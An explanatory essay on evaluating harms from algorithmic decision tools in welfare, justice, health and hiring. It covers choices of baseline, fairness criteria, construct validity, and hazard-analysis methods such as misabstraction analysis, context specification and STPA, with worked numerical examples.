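People who have lost something and the institution responsible tend to choose different baselines. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital whose system reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do. The system misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this with what would have happened if a doctor had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy overall, so the only fair comparison is with other possible outcomes under that policy.

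The welfare office could compare the tool with at least three baselines. The first is the office's reviewers. The second is no screening, which would mean paying every claim. The third is the best alternative policy, which might be to reject a claim only when a reviewer and the tool, working separately, both reject it. The table counts only eligible applicants.

| Baseline | Wrongly rejected under the baseline | Worse off with the tool alone | Better off with the tool alone |
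|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice: reviewers decide | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| No system: the office pays every claim | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Alternative: reject only if both reject | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The tool compares well only with current practice. The other baselines are not necessarily better, because paying every claim would cost money, and the double check would take up reviewers' time and let more ineligible claims through. But a supplier will prefer the comparison in the top row, and current practice may be a low standard, so an assessor should also report a comparison with at least one alternative the office could realistically adopt.

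Whoever lists the alternatives has a good deal of influence over the result. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle, and its passenger, Bob, is injured. The manufacturer had given the car two options, to hit the fence or to do nothing, and doing nothing would have injured him more severely. Bob thinks the car had a third option, which was to alert him, and he believes he would have steered clear. The manufacturer had excluded this option because its rules allow a driver 10 seconds to react and the crash was 8 seconds away.

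*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which an algorithm gave staff a risk score for each child. It compares the results with two baselines, staff deciding alone and the algorithm deciding alone. The algorithm had never decided alone, so the researchers estimated how it would have done. They assumed that children whom staff had chosen to investigate, but whom the algorithm would have passed over, would have been no worse off without the investigation. This assumption deliberately favoured the algorithm and guaranteed that it would appear to beat unaided staff, so a buyer can learn little from that comparison. The assumption is more useful for testing staff and algorithm together, because it makes the algorithm-alone baseline harder to beat, and the researchers found evidence in favour of the combination.

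### Counting the people who lose

An ordinary trial would not reveal the 10 people whom the tool harms. If the office sent similar batches of claims to the reviewers and the tool, it would learn that the reviewers wrongly reject 20 claims and the tool 15. The tool could be rejecting 15 valid claims that the reviewers would have approved, if the two make entirely different mistakes, or none, if the reviewers would have made all 15 of its mistakes too.

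Kallus (2022) warns in *What's the Harm?* that a change with no average effect may still leave many people worse off, and derives the narrowest possible limits on how many. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) notes that even a randomised trial generally cannot establish the exact share of people harmed.

Before release, an office can have its reviewers and the tool judge the same files, then count the errors they share. This works as long as the reviewers don't see the tool's answers and someone later establishes who was eligible. A doctor can't compare outcomes with and without a drug this directly, because the same patient can't both take it and not take it.

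*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that give an expert a shortlist of possible answers and require her to choose from it. If she would have been right on her own but the right answer is missing from the list, the system has caused harm in that case. The researchers could use people's unaided answers to estimate how often this would happen, without deploying the system. They had to assume that shortening a list never makes someone do worse if the right answer stays on it, which nobody can fully verify.

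Researchers tested this on noisy photographs that people had sorted into 16 categories. Every system that shortened the list of categories caused harm in some cases. When they set a 1 percent limit on such harm, the systems that made people most accurate exceeded it. The task was artificial and all mistakes counted equally, so the size of the effect may not carry over to medicine or welfare. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust average accuracy as a measure of harm.

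Counting winners and losers also has a flaw, which Sawant and Stensrud (2025) illustrate in *Counterfactual Harm* with hypothetical treatments for tuberculosis. They rank six outcomes from death (1) to a full cure without side effects (6).

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | One sixth of patients get outcome 1, five sixths get outcome 4 |
| Strong antibiotics | Half get outcome 2, half get outcome 5 |
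| Weak antibiotics | Five sixths get outcome 3, one sixth get outcome 6 |

At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet between two thirds and five sixths do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. A hospital that switched treatments whenever at least as many patients gained as lost could move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and leave most patients worse off than at the start. An office that compares each new version of a tool only with the previous version runs the same risk, so it should also compare each version with the original practice.

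Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utility instead, which always gives a consistent ranking. If the six ranks serve as utilities, all three options average 3.5. But a tool that rescues 15 people and harms 10 can have the same average as one that rescues 5 and harms none, so it makes sense to report the number of people harmed as well as the average.

It also matters who is harmed. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do the same amount of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Most people would feel differently about the policies if one harmed people more or less at random and the other harmed only poor African Americans. If the 10 newly rejected applicants all speak the office's language poorly, the office has a problem that the figure of 10 does not show.

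### Harms and wrongs

An office can also treat people badly without harming them. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished harming someone from wronging her, which means violating her rights. If the office secretly searches an applicant's medical records and then approves her claim, it has wronged her, although she may be no worse off. Someone who does not qualify loses money he was counting on when the office correctly rejects his claim, but the office has not wronged him.

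The tool has left the 10 newly rejected applicants worse off, and the office has wronged them, because the law entitled them to the money. On the counterfactual account, the tool has not left the 5 applicants whom either method would reject worse off, but the office has still wronged them. An assessment that counts only harms relative to current practice would leave out these 5. It would also miss complaints about secrecy or the lack of a hearing, which concern procedural fairness and are not captured by formulas.

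### Which errors to equalise

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the commercial risk score COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The score's supplier replied that a high score was equally reliable for both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) how both claims could be true.

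Consider a tool that flags defendants who are likely to miss a court hearing. Four quantities describe its performance for each group:

- The *base rate*, p, is the share of the group who would miss a hearing.
- The *true positive rate*, TPR, is the share of those people whom the tool flags.
- The *positive predictive value*, PPV, is the share of flagged people who would in fact miss a hearing.
- The *false positive rate*, FPR, is the share of people who would attend but whom the tool flags anyway.

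The last of these follows from the other three. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags TPR × p × N. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing by the (1 − p) × N people who would attend gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose TPR and PPV are both 0.6 in two groups of 1,000 defendants, but the base rate is 50 percent in one group and 20 percent in the other.

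| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss a hearing | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Would attend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

The tool flags the same share of absentees in both groups, and the same share of flagged people in each group miss court. But someone who would have come to court is four times as likely to be flagged if she belongs to the group with the higher rate of absence. No adjustment can make all three measures equal unless both groups miss court at the same rate, the tool never flags anyone wrongly, or it never flags anyone correctly.

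The court could equalise the false positive rates by lowering the higher one to 10 percent, but with flags of the same reliability, the tool would then find only 15 percent of absentees in that group, compared with 60 percent in the other. It could instead raise the lower rate to 40 percent, but that would wrongly flag 240 more people and help nobody. Frej Klem Thomsen argues in *Algorithmic indirect discrimination, fairness and harm* that indirect discrimination by algorithms is morally bad because of the harm it causes. On that view, there is no reason to equalise the rates by harming more people.

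The choice of standard depends on what the court does with a flag, so the same model, with the same error rates, would be unfair in one courthouse and acceptable in another. If judges jail the people the tool flags, a false positive can make someone lose her job, and the gap between the two groups' false positive rates, 40 and 10 percent, is a serious objection. If the court sends them a reminder and a bus ticket, a false positive does almost no harm. The people at risk are then the absentees the tool fails to flag, who make up 40 percent of absentees in each group.

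Skewed records can also create part of the apparent conflict between criteria. If a tool predicts rearrest, for example, p partly reflects where the police patrol.

### Who decides

Disputes about acceptable errors often look like disputes about facts. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service, by comparing photographs of members of Congress with arrest photographs. It reported false matches, and a disproportionate 40 percent of the members affected were people of colour. Amazon objected that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommended for such a sensitive task.

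Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Amazon and the ACLU had different ideas of protection. Amazon judged the service by the specifications it had agreed with its customers. The ACLU was concerned with people who had made no such agreement and might encounter the service through the police. Rerunning the test at a higher threshold would have changed the number of false matches but not shown whose idea of protection should apply.

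In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of the paper, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) distinguish two conditions that people tend to confuse in such disputes. *Normative uncertainty* means that a standard exists but the designers do not yet know enough about it. For example, the welfare office may not know whether applicants would rather hear bad news by letter or by telephone, but it can ask them. *Normative indeterminacy* means that there is no prior standard or consensus to find. If the office asks whether quicker decisions for everyone would justify a few more wrongful rejections, a survey will show how opinion divides but will not uncover an existing answer.

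Dobbe and colleagues think AI researchers too often treat indeterminacy as uncertainty, and they explain this with the puzzle of a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time. Some philosophers believe that an exact number of grains separates a heap from a non-heap, even if nobody knows it. Researchers who try to learn human values by observing behaviour make a similar assumption. Other philosophers hold that nothing in the world fixes the boundary, and the corresponding response to AI is to refuse systems that impose one ranking of values. Others hold that each community fixes the boundary by agreeing how to use the word, and the corresponding response is to negotiate measures of equitable outcomes. Dobbe and colleagues regard all three approaches as useful but incomplete.

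Dobbe and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of *parity*. Two options are on a par if people can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equal. One sign of parity is that slightly improving one option does not make it better than the other. If quick and careful decisions were equal in value, making the quick ones an hour quicker would make them the better option, and it plainly doesn't. In such cases, Chang writes, "it may matter very much which you choose". She was thinking of one person making a choice. In a welfare office, the people choosing have different interests and unequal power, so Dobbe and colleagues call the choice political.

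For this reason, Dobbe and colleagues want developers to treat dissent as feedback, an idea they take from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's work on democracy. Most feedback stays within the terms its designers set. Applicants may rate the clarity of a rejection letter from one to five, but they cannot use that rating to object to the office scoring households at all. Dissent of that kind challenges the specification itself. Dobbe and colleagues recommend channels for it when developers define the problem, choose what information the model will use, tune the model, and put it into service.

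Once a system is in service, people need to be able to leave it (*exit*) or change it (*voice*), and Dobbe and colleagues want them to have both. Benefit applicants can seldom leave because they need the money, so the office owes them a stronger voice than a shop owes its customers.

One objection is that the deliberation may never end. Every new participant can raise a new concern, and Dobbe and colleagues themselves quote a classic planning essay's claim that social problems are never solved, only "re-solved—over and over again". Delay is also harmful if the current practice is bad. While the welfare office deliberates, its reviewers keep wrongly rejecting 20 people a month.

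Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard both to include enough people and to reach a resolution. They propose settling in advance only the disagreements that would prevent the system from working, and leaving the people involved to work out the rest as they gain experience with it. If dissent persists, not building the system should remain an option.

This reply limits the agenda, but someone must still decide which disagreements are serious enough to block the project, and an office that wants the tool will be inclined to find few. The option not to build also favours current practice, which harms people too. Dobbe and colleagues' framework is conceptual, and they report no trial of it. At a minimum, the office could name the person who will decide, set a date, and publish the objections it has overruled. A later section covers how well consultation works in practice.

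### What counts as seeing the harm

Even if everyone agrees on the baseline, the criterion and the decision-maker, the office still needs a way to identify wrongful rejections. Suppose it counts successful appeals. The reviewers wrongly reject 20 people, and 10 of them appeal and win. The tool wrongly rejects 15, but news coverage of it encourages more people to appeal, and 12 of the 15 win. The official count rises from 10 to 12 even though the number of wrongful rejections has fallen.

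In this example, wrongful rejection is the *construct*, the concept the office wants to measure, and successful appeals are a stand-in for it. *Construct validity* is how well a measurement captures its construct. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this idea from the social sciences into research on algorithmic fairness in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argue that many harms attributed to algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the way designers measure it.

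The best-known case is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra-care programmes. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined its scores at a large hospital. The programmes were for patients with the greatest medical needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care. Cost is a tempting stand-in for medical need because sick people generally need expensive treatment and insurers already have the figures.

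Unequal access to care makes cost an unreliable measure of need. The American health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups, so it gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients in the group selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

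A test of predictive accuracy would not have exposed the problem, because the algorithm was good at predicting what its designers told it to predict. Jacobs and Wallach describe several other checks that could have. Evaluators can ask whether a measure covers the whole construct; costs, for example, leave out untreated illnesses. They can compare it with other measures of the same thing, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they counted chronic illnesses. They can also check whether it picks up things it should not, such as the quality of a patient's insurance, and examine what happens when people act on it. These checks differ from testing *reliability*, which is whether a measure gives similar results when repeated, since billing records may be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing.

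Wallach and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to generative AI in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They separate the broad concept people have in mind from an explicit definition of it, the instrument that measures it, and the resulting measurements. For example, an office worried that caseworkers will rely too much on the tool could define over-reliance as accepting a wrong recommendation that the caseworker would have rejected without the tool. The instrument could be a set of practice files with deliberate errors, and the measurement would be the share of errors that caseworkers miss when using the tool but catch when working alone.

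Keeping these steps apart lets people without technical training dispute the definition before anyone builds the test. A caseworker might point out that colleagues sometimes accept a recommendation they doubt because overruling it takes 20 minutes of paperwork. The proposed definition would count that as over-reliance, even though the remedy would be less paperwork rather than more training. The next section describes how to collect such local knowledge and turn it into constructs.

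No measure captures need perfectly. Even a count of chronic illnesses includes only those that a doctor has diagnosed, so it too understates the needs of people who rarely see one. A measure's validity is therefore a matter of degree and depends on how it is used. Predicted cost is a good measure for an insurer setting next year's budget but a poor one for deciding who needs a nurse.

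## Describing the setting on paper

A caseworker who knows that overruling a tool takes 20 minutes of paperwork could tell an assessor before the office buys the tool. Assessors can use several methods to collect and organize such knowledge while the system is still a proposal. Misabstraction analysis checks a design document for what it leaves out. Context specification turns people's worries into things an evaluator can observe. Hazard analysis, a practice from safety engineering, starts with a loss and works back to whoever could have prevented it.

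### What a specification leaves out

A supplier often designs a system from a written specification without having worked in the office that will use it. If the specification omits something important, the system may lack it too. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) defines a *misabstraction* as a representation that omits critical information about a setting and so causes problems when people apply it there. For example, designers may not realise how much a caseworker learns about a client by talking face to face. If their tool replaces part of that conversation, the caseworker knows less about the client.

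Selbst and colleagues described the errors of abstraction that people make when they build models. De Troya and colleagues divide an organisation into four frames and look for similar errors in each. They tried this on a tender, or invitation to suppliers, from UWV, the Dutch public employment service, which wanted a system to match jobseekers with vacancies by their skills. The researchers analysed the six of the tender's 17 documents that were about system requirements, and they found a gap in every frame.

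| Frame | What it covers | Gap in the tender | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Model, data, software, measures of performance | No standard for the quality of matches, overall or for different groups | The supplier meets the contract with matches that are poor, or worse for some groups |
| Operational | The people who use the system and their control over it | Caseworkers can send the supplier feedback, but it is unclear whether they will see why the system made a match | They cannot spot a discriminatory pattern |
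| Organisational | Management, training, contracts, complaints | No route for jobseekers to complain about the system | Jobseekers give up, or get a poor answer |
| Institutional | Laws, standards, informal norms | Privacy law appears, non-discrimination law does not | The supplier has no instruction to test for bias or correct it |

For each gap, the analyst records five things. With the missing complaints route, they are:

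1. *The frame.* This gap is organisational.
2. *The factor left out.* Jobseekers may need to contest treatment that seems unfair.
3. *The mismatch between design and use.* UWV may already have a complaints department, but the tender does not connect it to the new system, so the supplier has no reason to plan for it.
4. *The resulting limitation.* Jobseekers struggle to describe what went wrong, and the staff who answer them may not know how the system works.
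5. *The consequence.* Someone who misses out on jobs because of bad recommendations has no effective way to get them corrected.

The analyst then follows each consequence into the other frames. Suppose caseworkers cannot tell why the system makes its matches, so they send the supplier no feedback. The developers may take the silence to mean that the system is working well. A problem that began with the caseworkers' screens then stays in the model and harms jobseekers.

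The tender covered security and privacy in detail, so brevity doesn't explain the gaps. But UWV may still address in practice what the tender leaves out, since it has to obey non-discrimination law whether or not it reminds the supplier. Nobody had built the system yet, so the consequences are predictions. The analysis is still worth doing, because UWV could add a required level of accuracy for each group before it signs the contract.

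Gaps outside the algorithmic frame can matter a lot even when the technology works. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two projects in a large public school system. One estimated children's body measurements from photographs, and the other looked for early signs of learning difficulties in recordings of pupils reading. Both were technically promising but stalled. Extending the photograph project's data collection to more schools took over six months because each site had to approve it, and the project also depended on qualified staff to whom schools could refer children. These are cases of delay rather than harm, but a school that flags children it cannot help may do them more harm than good.

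### From a worry to something observable

Misabstraction analysis relies on someone noticing what a document lacks. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) instead starts with what people in the setting care about. Its method is the first step of the CIRCLE framework mentioned earlier.

The team first gathers basic facts about the people involved, the purpose of the system, the constraints on the work, and the rules that apply. It then uses interviews, workshops and documents to find out what matters to those people. The team groups their concerns into constructs and, for each one, describes a *linking mechanism*, a plausible path from the system's behaviour, through the way people use it, to an outcome. The result is a *Context Brief*, which sets out the constructs, the signs that would reveal them, and what remains uncertain.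 A language model can help by summarising policies and suggesting topics. But informal workarounds and time pressure seldom appear in policies, so the team usually has to learn about them by talking to people.

Holmes and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary publicly owned rail operator that has 1,000 employees and is hiring controllers for 20 regions. A purchased tool ranks the applicants, and human resources (HR) staff can question a chatbot about them. People at the company have four worries: whether the tool saves time or creates rework, whether staff rely on it too much, whether it shifts liability to frontline workers, and who gains from it while others take on new risks. The table follows the second worry from start to finish.

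| Step | Entry for the rail operator |
|---|---|
| Worry | "Are employees over-relying on the tool and losing critical skills?" |
| Construct | Over-reliance |
| Conditions in the office | Many applications, little time, little insight into how the tool works, a growing habit of trusting the top of the list |
| Linking mechanism | Screeners in a hurry follow the ranking instead of forming their own view |
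| Observable signs | How often screeners override the ranking, and in which direction; whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application |
| Where to collect them | In the office during real work, because the model's outputs alone cannot reveal them |
| Uncertainty | Whether anyone records overrides |

The uncertainty in the last row is worth resolving before the purchase, since the operator can require a log of overrides in the contract. If the log shows that screeners rarely override the ranking, they may be trusting it blindly, or the ranking may be good. To find out which, the operator could ask experienced staff to judge a sample of applications without seeing the scores, then compare their choices with the screeners'.

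The construct also covers only the first of the two parts of the original worry, and leaves out lost skills. A screener might follow the tool every day for a year and still judge applications well without it, while another might overrule it often but badly because she is out of practice. To learn about lost skills, the operator would need a second construct and different evidence, such as how well screeners judge practice applications unaided before the tool arrives and again a year later.

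Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that an invented company can't reproduce the politics and history of a real one. They want trials in real organisations, but many of these lack the skills to run such an exercise or have incomplete and outdated records. So far, the example explains the method but provides no evidence that the method improves decisions.

### Working back from a loss

Safety engineers have more experience with the third method, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). It grew out of work by the engineer Nancy Leveson, who argued that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended, because nobody adequately controls how the components interact. "Control" here includes a doctor's order or a manager's rule as well as a signal to a machine.

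*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems. A Dutch project was designing software to warn clinicians of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. A Canadian project was developing an automatic insulin pump that learns each patient's needs. The third system was text-to-image software that artists use to sketch scenes for videos. The steps for the sepsis alert are as follows.

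1. *Identify losses and hazards.* A loss occurs when something that a person or group values suffers. The worst loss here is the death or injury of a baby, but the list also includes clinicians' time, the physician's reputation and the patient's privacy. One hazard that could lead to a death is that the clinician misdiagnoses the baby.
2. *Draw the control structure.* This diagram shows who or what directs each part of the system and what feedback comes back. If the clinician may ignore an alarm, she controls how the alert affects care. If the hospital requires her to act on every alarm, the alert constrains her.
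3. *Identify unsafe control actions.* For each action in the diagram, the analyst considers what would happen if someone failed to take it, took it when it was not needed, or took it at the wrong time. For example, the clinician might order a blood test too late.
4. *Write loss scenarios.* These explain why the unsafe action might happen. The clinician may not understand what set off the alarm, or nobody may have taught her how to use the system.

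The analysts then turn the scenarios into safety requirements. For the scenario in which the clinician does not understand the alarm, they might require the screen to display the readings that triggered it.

Rismani and colleagues drew nine control diagrams, three for each system, and found that the method needed only a few changes to suit AI. The main change was to consider social harms, drawn from published lists, as well as deaths, injuries and damage to property. In all three cases, they found that teams responsible for different parts of development often had no way to report problems to one another. People who build an image generator, for instance, often use pictures that another group collected earlier, with no feedback between the two.

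The lead author carried out the analyses, and co-authors and outside experts checked them. The results show that STPA can be used on quite different kinds of AI and produces detailed scenarios. The study did not compare those scenarios with another method's or with harms that later occurred, so it can't show how many of the real dangers STPA finds.

A control diagram also helps an assessor decide what to measure. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues reviewed 791 measures of fairness, privacy and other ethical principles from 257 computing papers. About 57 percent of the measures assessed the model, 43 percent its outputs, and 25 percent how users interact with those outputs (a measure could count in more than one group). They found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of a single component to a harm that users experienced. Only 27 percent of the measures came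 with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result.

The review included only computing papers, so it may have missed such tracing in medical or social science journals. Still, the gap it describes matters to anyone choosing tests. Scoring a chatbot's answers for offensive language can reveal a hazard, but someone has to study the people who read those answers to learn whether they were hurt. In the rail operator's diagram, the harm falls on an applicant who never gets an interview, several steps away from any test of the ranking model.

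### Beyond the caseworker's desk

A control structure can extend to complaints offices, courts and elected politicians. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to Avola, a program that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare. Avola applies rules that people have written from the law and learns nothing from data, but even programs like this can need this kind of analysis.

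The city lists Avola in its public register of algorithms. The researchers drew a map of the system, mainly from that entry, and asked people from the city, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups to correct it. They used the results to write four loss scenarios, each reaching further from the caseworker's desk:

- An applicant's record is out of date, and Avola gives a wrong recommendation. The caseworker accepts it because she thinks the program simply applies the law.
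- The applicant complains, and the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city does not track error rates, so it may never notice that other people have the same problem.
- The applicant turns to the ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the city. The city's assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights mentions "legal tests" but gives no details, so the ombudsman cannot check how the program applies the law.
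- Campaigners consider going to court but have no figures on Avola's errors. The rights assessment states that errors are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

The researchers found no evidence of violations in the rights assessment, so these scenarios describe only what could happen. They are useful because they show that several safeguards depend on the same missing information. If a city began counting errors, it would help its developers, the ombudsman and the courts. Reviewing each safeguard separately would make this shared benefit hard to see.

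### Finding the people affected

In misabstraction analysis, the assessor finds affected people by asking who bears the consequences of each omission. In the Dutch tender, this leads from the supplier to caseworkers, then to jobseekers and the staff who handle complaints. It can also identify people who never use the system, such as employers. De Troya and colleagues note that a biased recommender may leave employers with fewer qualified applicants.

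A team doing context specification lists stakeholders using organisation charts, emails about the purchase and informal knowledge of who is involved. Holmes and colleagues want the list to include people who could gain or lose from how the evaluators define success. Their list for the rail operator includes the job candidates, but their short sample brief names only the HR screeners, the hiring manager and a representative of the operations department. The brief is only an illustration, but a real one could also omit the candidates because, unlike staff, they do not attend the meetings.

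Analysts using STPA consider non-users at the first step, because each loss is a loss to someone. For the sepsis alert, the premature babies come first on the list, though they will never use the alert. But the list depends on whom the analysts consult. For the image generators, Rismani and colleagues interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15, drawn from people who help develop such models and artists who use them. The resulting losses include creativity, diversity and reputation, but none refers specifically to artists whose pictures the developers used for training.

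The Avola workshops showed how much the map depends on who takes part. City staff added the aldermen who commission the program and the politicians above them. Civil society staff added routes for complaints outside the city government, such as the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked who had taken part in the rights assessment and whether it still applied to the current version. The ombudsman's staff added the least, but they added counsellors an applicant might turn to and organisations that support young people. One of the ombudsman's staff observed that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

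An assessor can combine these approaches by starting with the losses, tracing each one until it affects someone outside the organisation, and asking people in different roles who else to add. For the rail operator, this would soon identify passengers. Holmes and colleagues describe the controllers' posts as safety-critical and warn that the tool's criteria may not match the skills needed to manage disruption. If they don't match, passengers would be among those harmed, yet neither the list nor the brief includes them.

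### One hiring tool, three descriptions

Holmes and colleagues applied only their own method to the rail operator's tool. The table adds what the other two methods would probably reveal, assuming the operator's contract resembles the Dutch tender.

| | Misabstraction analysis | Context specification | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Contract and specification | What people in the setting worry about | Losses, and who could prevent them |
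| Characteristic finding | The contract sets no standard for the ranking and gives rejected candidates no way to query it | Busy screeners have begun to trust the top of the list | Nobody learns how rejected candidates would have performed |
| Main blind spot | Habits that conflict with an adequate document | Problems that no participant raises | Influence between people that is neither control nor feedback |

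The STPA finding comes from looking for missing feedback in the control diagram. The operations department will eventually complain if a screener picks a poor controller, but she hears nothing if she rejects someone who would have been excellent, so neither she nor the supplier can learn from the mistake. Staff might not mention such mistakes in an interview because they have never seen one happen. The operator could create some feedback by interviewing a few low-ranked applicants chosen at random.

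All three methods could reveal that screeners rely too heavily on the ranking, but they lead to different remedies. An analyst who reads the contract might add a requirement that the tool show its reasons. A team writing a Context Brief would arrange to record when screeners override the ranking. An analyst using STPA might recommend that screeners read each application before they see its rank. These remedies are compatible, and an operator with enough time would benefit from all of them. An operator with only a day before the contract is due should probably read the contract, because the supplier may charge for changes after signing. STPA needs more time and expertise than a small office may have.

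### What nobody in the room knows

An analyst can list only the hazards that someone knows about or can imagine. De Troya and colleagues accept that their framework will not reveal every important factor, but they argue that much of the missing knowledge already exists among people who do not know that others need it. A caseworker may never have told the procurement department what she needs to see on her screen, because she did not know the department was writing a specification.

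The Avola study supports this reply, because its participants identified hazards that the researchers could not have found from the register alone. But the study involved only eight people, six of whom took part in the mapping, and none of the eight was a welfare applicant or a frontline caseworker. A legal adviser at a civil society organisation suggested that caseworkers might hesitate to disagree with Avola because they would have to justify themselves to quality-control staff. Research on other systems makes this plausible, but a caseworker could have said whether it was true.

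Some hazards will remain unknown even after the analyst has consulted the right people. Nobody at the rail operator can say how applicants will rewrite their CVs for a tool they have not yet encountered. The analyst may guess that applicants will do this, perhaps with the help of a language model's list of possible harms, but she needs a pilot or records from a similar system elsewhere to confirm it.

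### Context that people keep remaking

Dourish raises a more fundamental objection in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context*, a 2004 paper about devices that sense their surroundings. He argues that people create the context of an activity as they carry it out. He therefore thinks engineers are mistaken to treat context as information that they can define in advance, that stays the same from one occasion to the next, and that is separate from what people are doing. For example, when two friends discuss a book in a public place, the place is only background. If one of them then remarks that the place is too public, it becomes the subject of the conversation.

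If Dourish is right, no Context Brief can fully describe a setting. The rail operator might record that screeners are free to override the ranking. If a manager later asks a screener, in front of her colleagues, why she ignored the top candidate, the screeners may understand the rule differently even though its wording hasn't changed.

De Troya and colleagues agree with much of this and cite Dourish themselves. They do not present their framework as a complete record. They use it to prompt reflection, including about who decided which parts of the setting were relevant. STPA users also expect to repeat its steps over a system's life. Holmes and colleagues suggest comparing successive briefs to see how concerns change.

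Dourish wanted designers to help people as they continually define and negotiate context, for instance by letting users see more of what a system is doing. An assessor could do something similar by dating each description of the setting, naming someone who can amend it, and reviewing it whenever staff change how they work.

The objection applies most strongly to software that stores a fixed description of its surroundings and acts on it automatically. People who read a brief can notice that it is out of date. Some findings also stay true longer than others. If a contract gives rejected candidates no way to complain, that will not change with the screeners' opinion of the ranking, but a statement such as "screeners exercise independent judgement" needs checking much more often.

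De Troya and colleagues heard a related objection in the Avola workshops. A member of the ombudsman's staff said that their work concerned "the human interest", while the map was drawn from the point of view of systems. Rismani and colleagues concede that describing relationships as control and feedback can miss shared decisions and social influence. In the example above, the manager gave no order, so the diagram might not show that anything had changed. This is a reason to keep interview notes with the diagram, so that readers can see what it leaves out.

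### Would another team find the same things?

If two competent teams described the same office and found different hazards, it would be unclear how much to trust either. The available evidence on this is not encouraging. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared STPA with two other methods. Analysts using STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods showed only weak to moderate consistency when the same people repeated their work, and only weak to moderate accuracy against a reference standard.

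A later study, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2024) by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, tested agreement between different people. Thirty experts spent a total of 180 hours using three methods for explaining accidents, one of which, STAMP-CAST, rests on the same theory of accidents as STPA. Agreement between analysts was again weak to moderate, though significantly better for STAMP-CAST than for the other two. This is indirect evidence about STPA, and it may overstate how well STPA analysts would agree, because people who analyse an accident already know what went wrong. Misabstraction analysis and context specification are newer, and the papers that introduced them report no test of this kind.

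Analysts may disagree because each sees part of the truth. Dallat and Salmon studied a related method, Net-HARMS, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*. Participants performed poorly individually, but pooling their analyses improved validity significantly. Experts who reviewed the "false alarms" also thought some might be credible risks. An office that merges the lists of two people working separately should therefore miss fewer hazards than if it relied on either one. The merged list will be longer, though, and the office will still have to decide which hazards to deal with first.

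Before merging the lists, the office can use the overlap to estimate how many hazards both analysts missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one analyst finds 20 hazards and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second analyst found half of the first one's hazards, so her 15 may be about half of all the hazards, for a total of 30. Together they have listed 25, leaving about five that neither has found. The calculation assumes that the analysts work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. But two people with similar training tend to notice and overlook the same things, so the number missing is probably higher.

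## Experiments in predicting harm

Every method in the previous section depends on someone imagining what could go wrong. Researchers have tested how well developers and language models do this, and whether prompts, lists or past cases help them. Most of these experiments score the number, variety or plausibility of the predicted harms. Few check the predictions against later events, so the scores mostly don't measure how accurate the predictions are.

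### What researchers leave out

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asked authors to describe how their work could be misused and what would happen if it failed. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) examines these statements from 35 papers. The phrase "failures of imagination" comes from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who blamed bad forecasts on visions of the future that were too limited to include what was coming.

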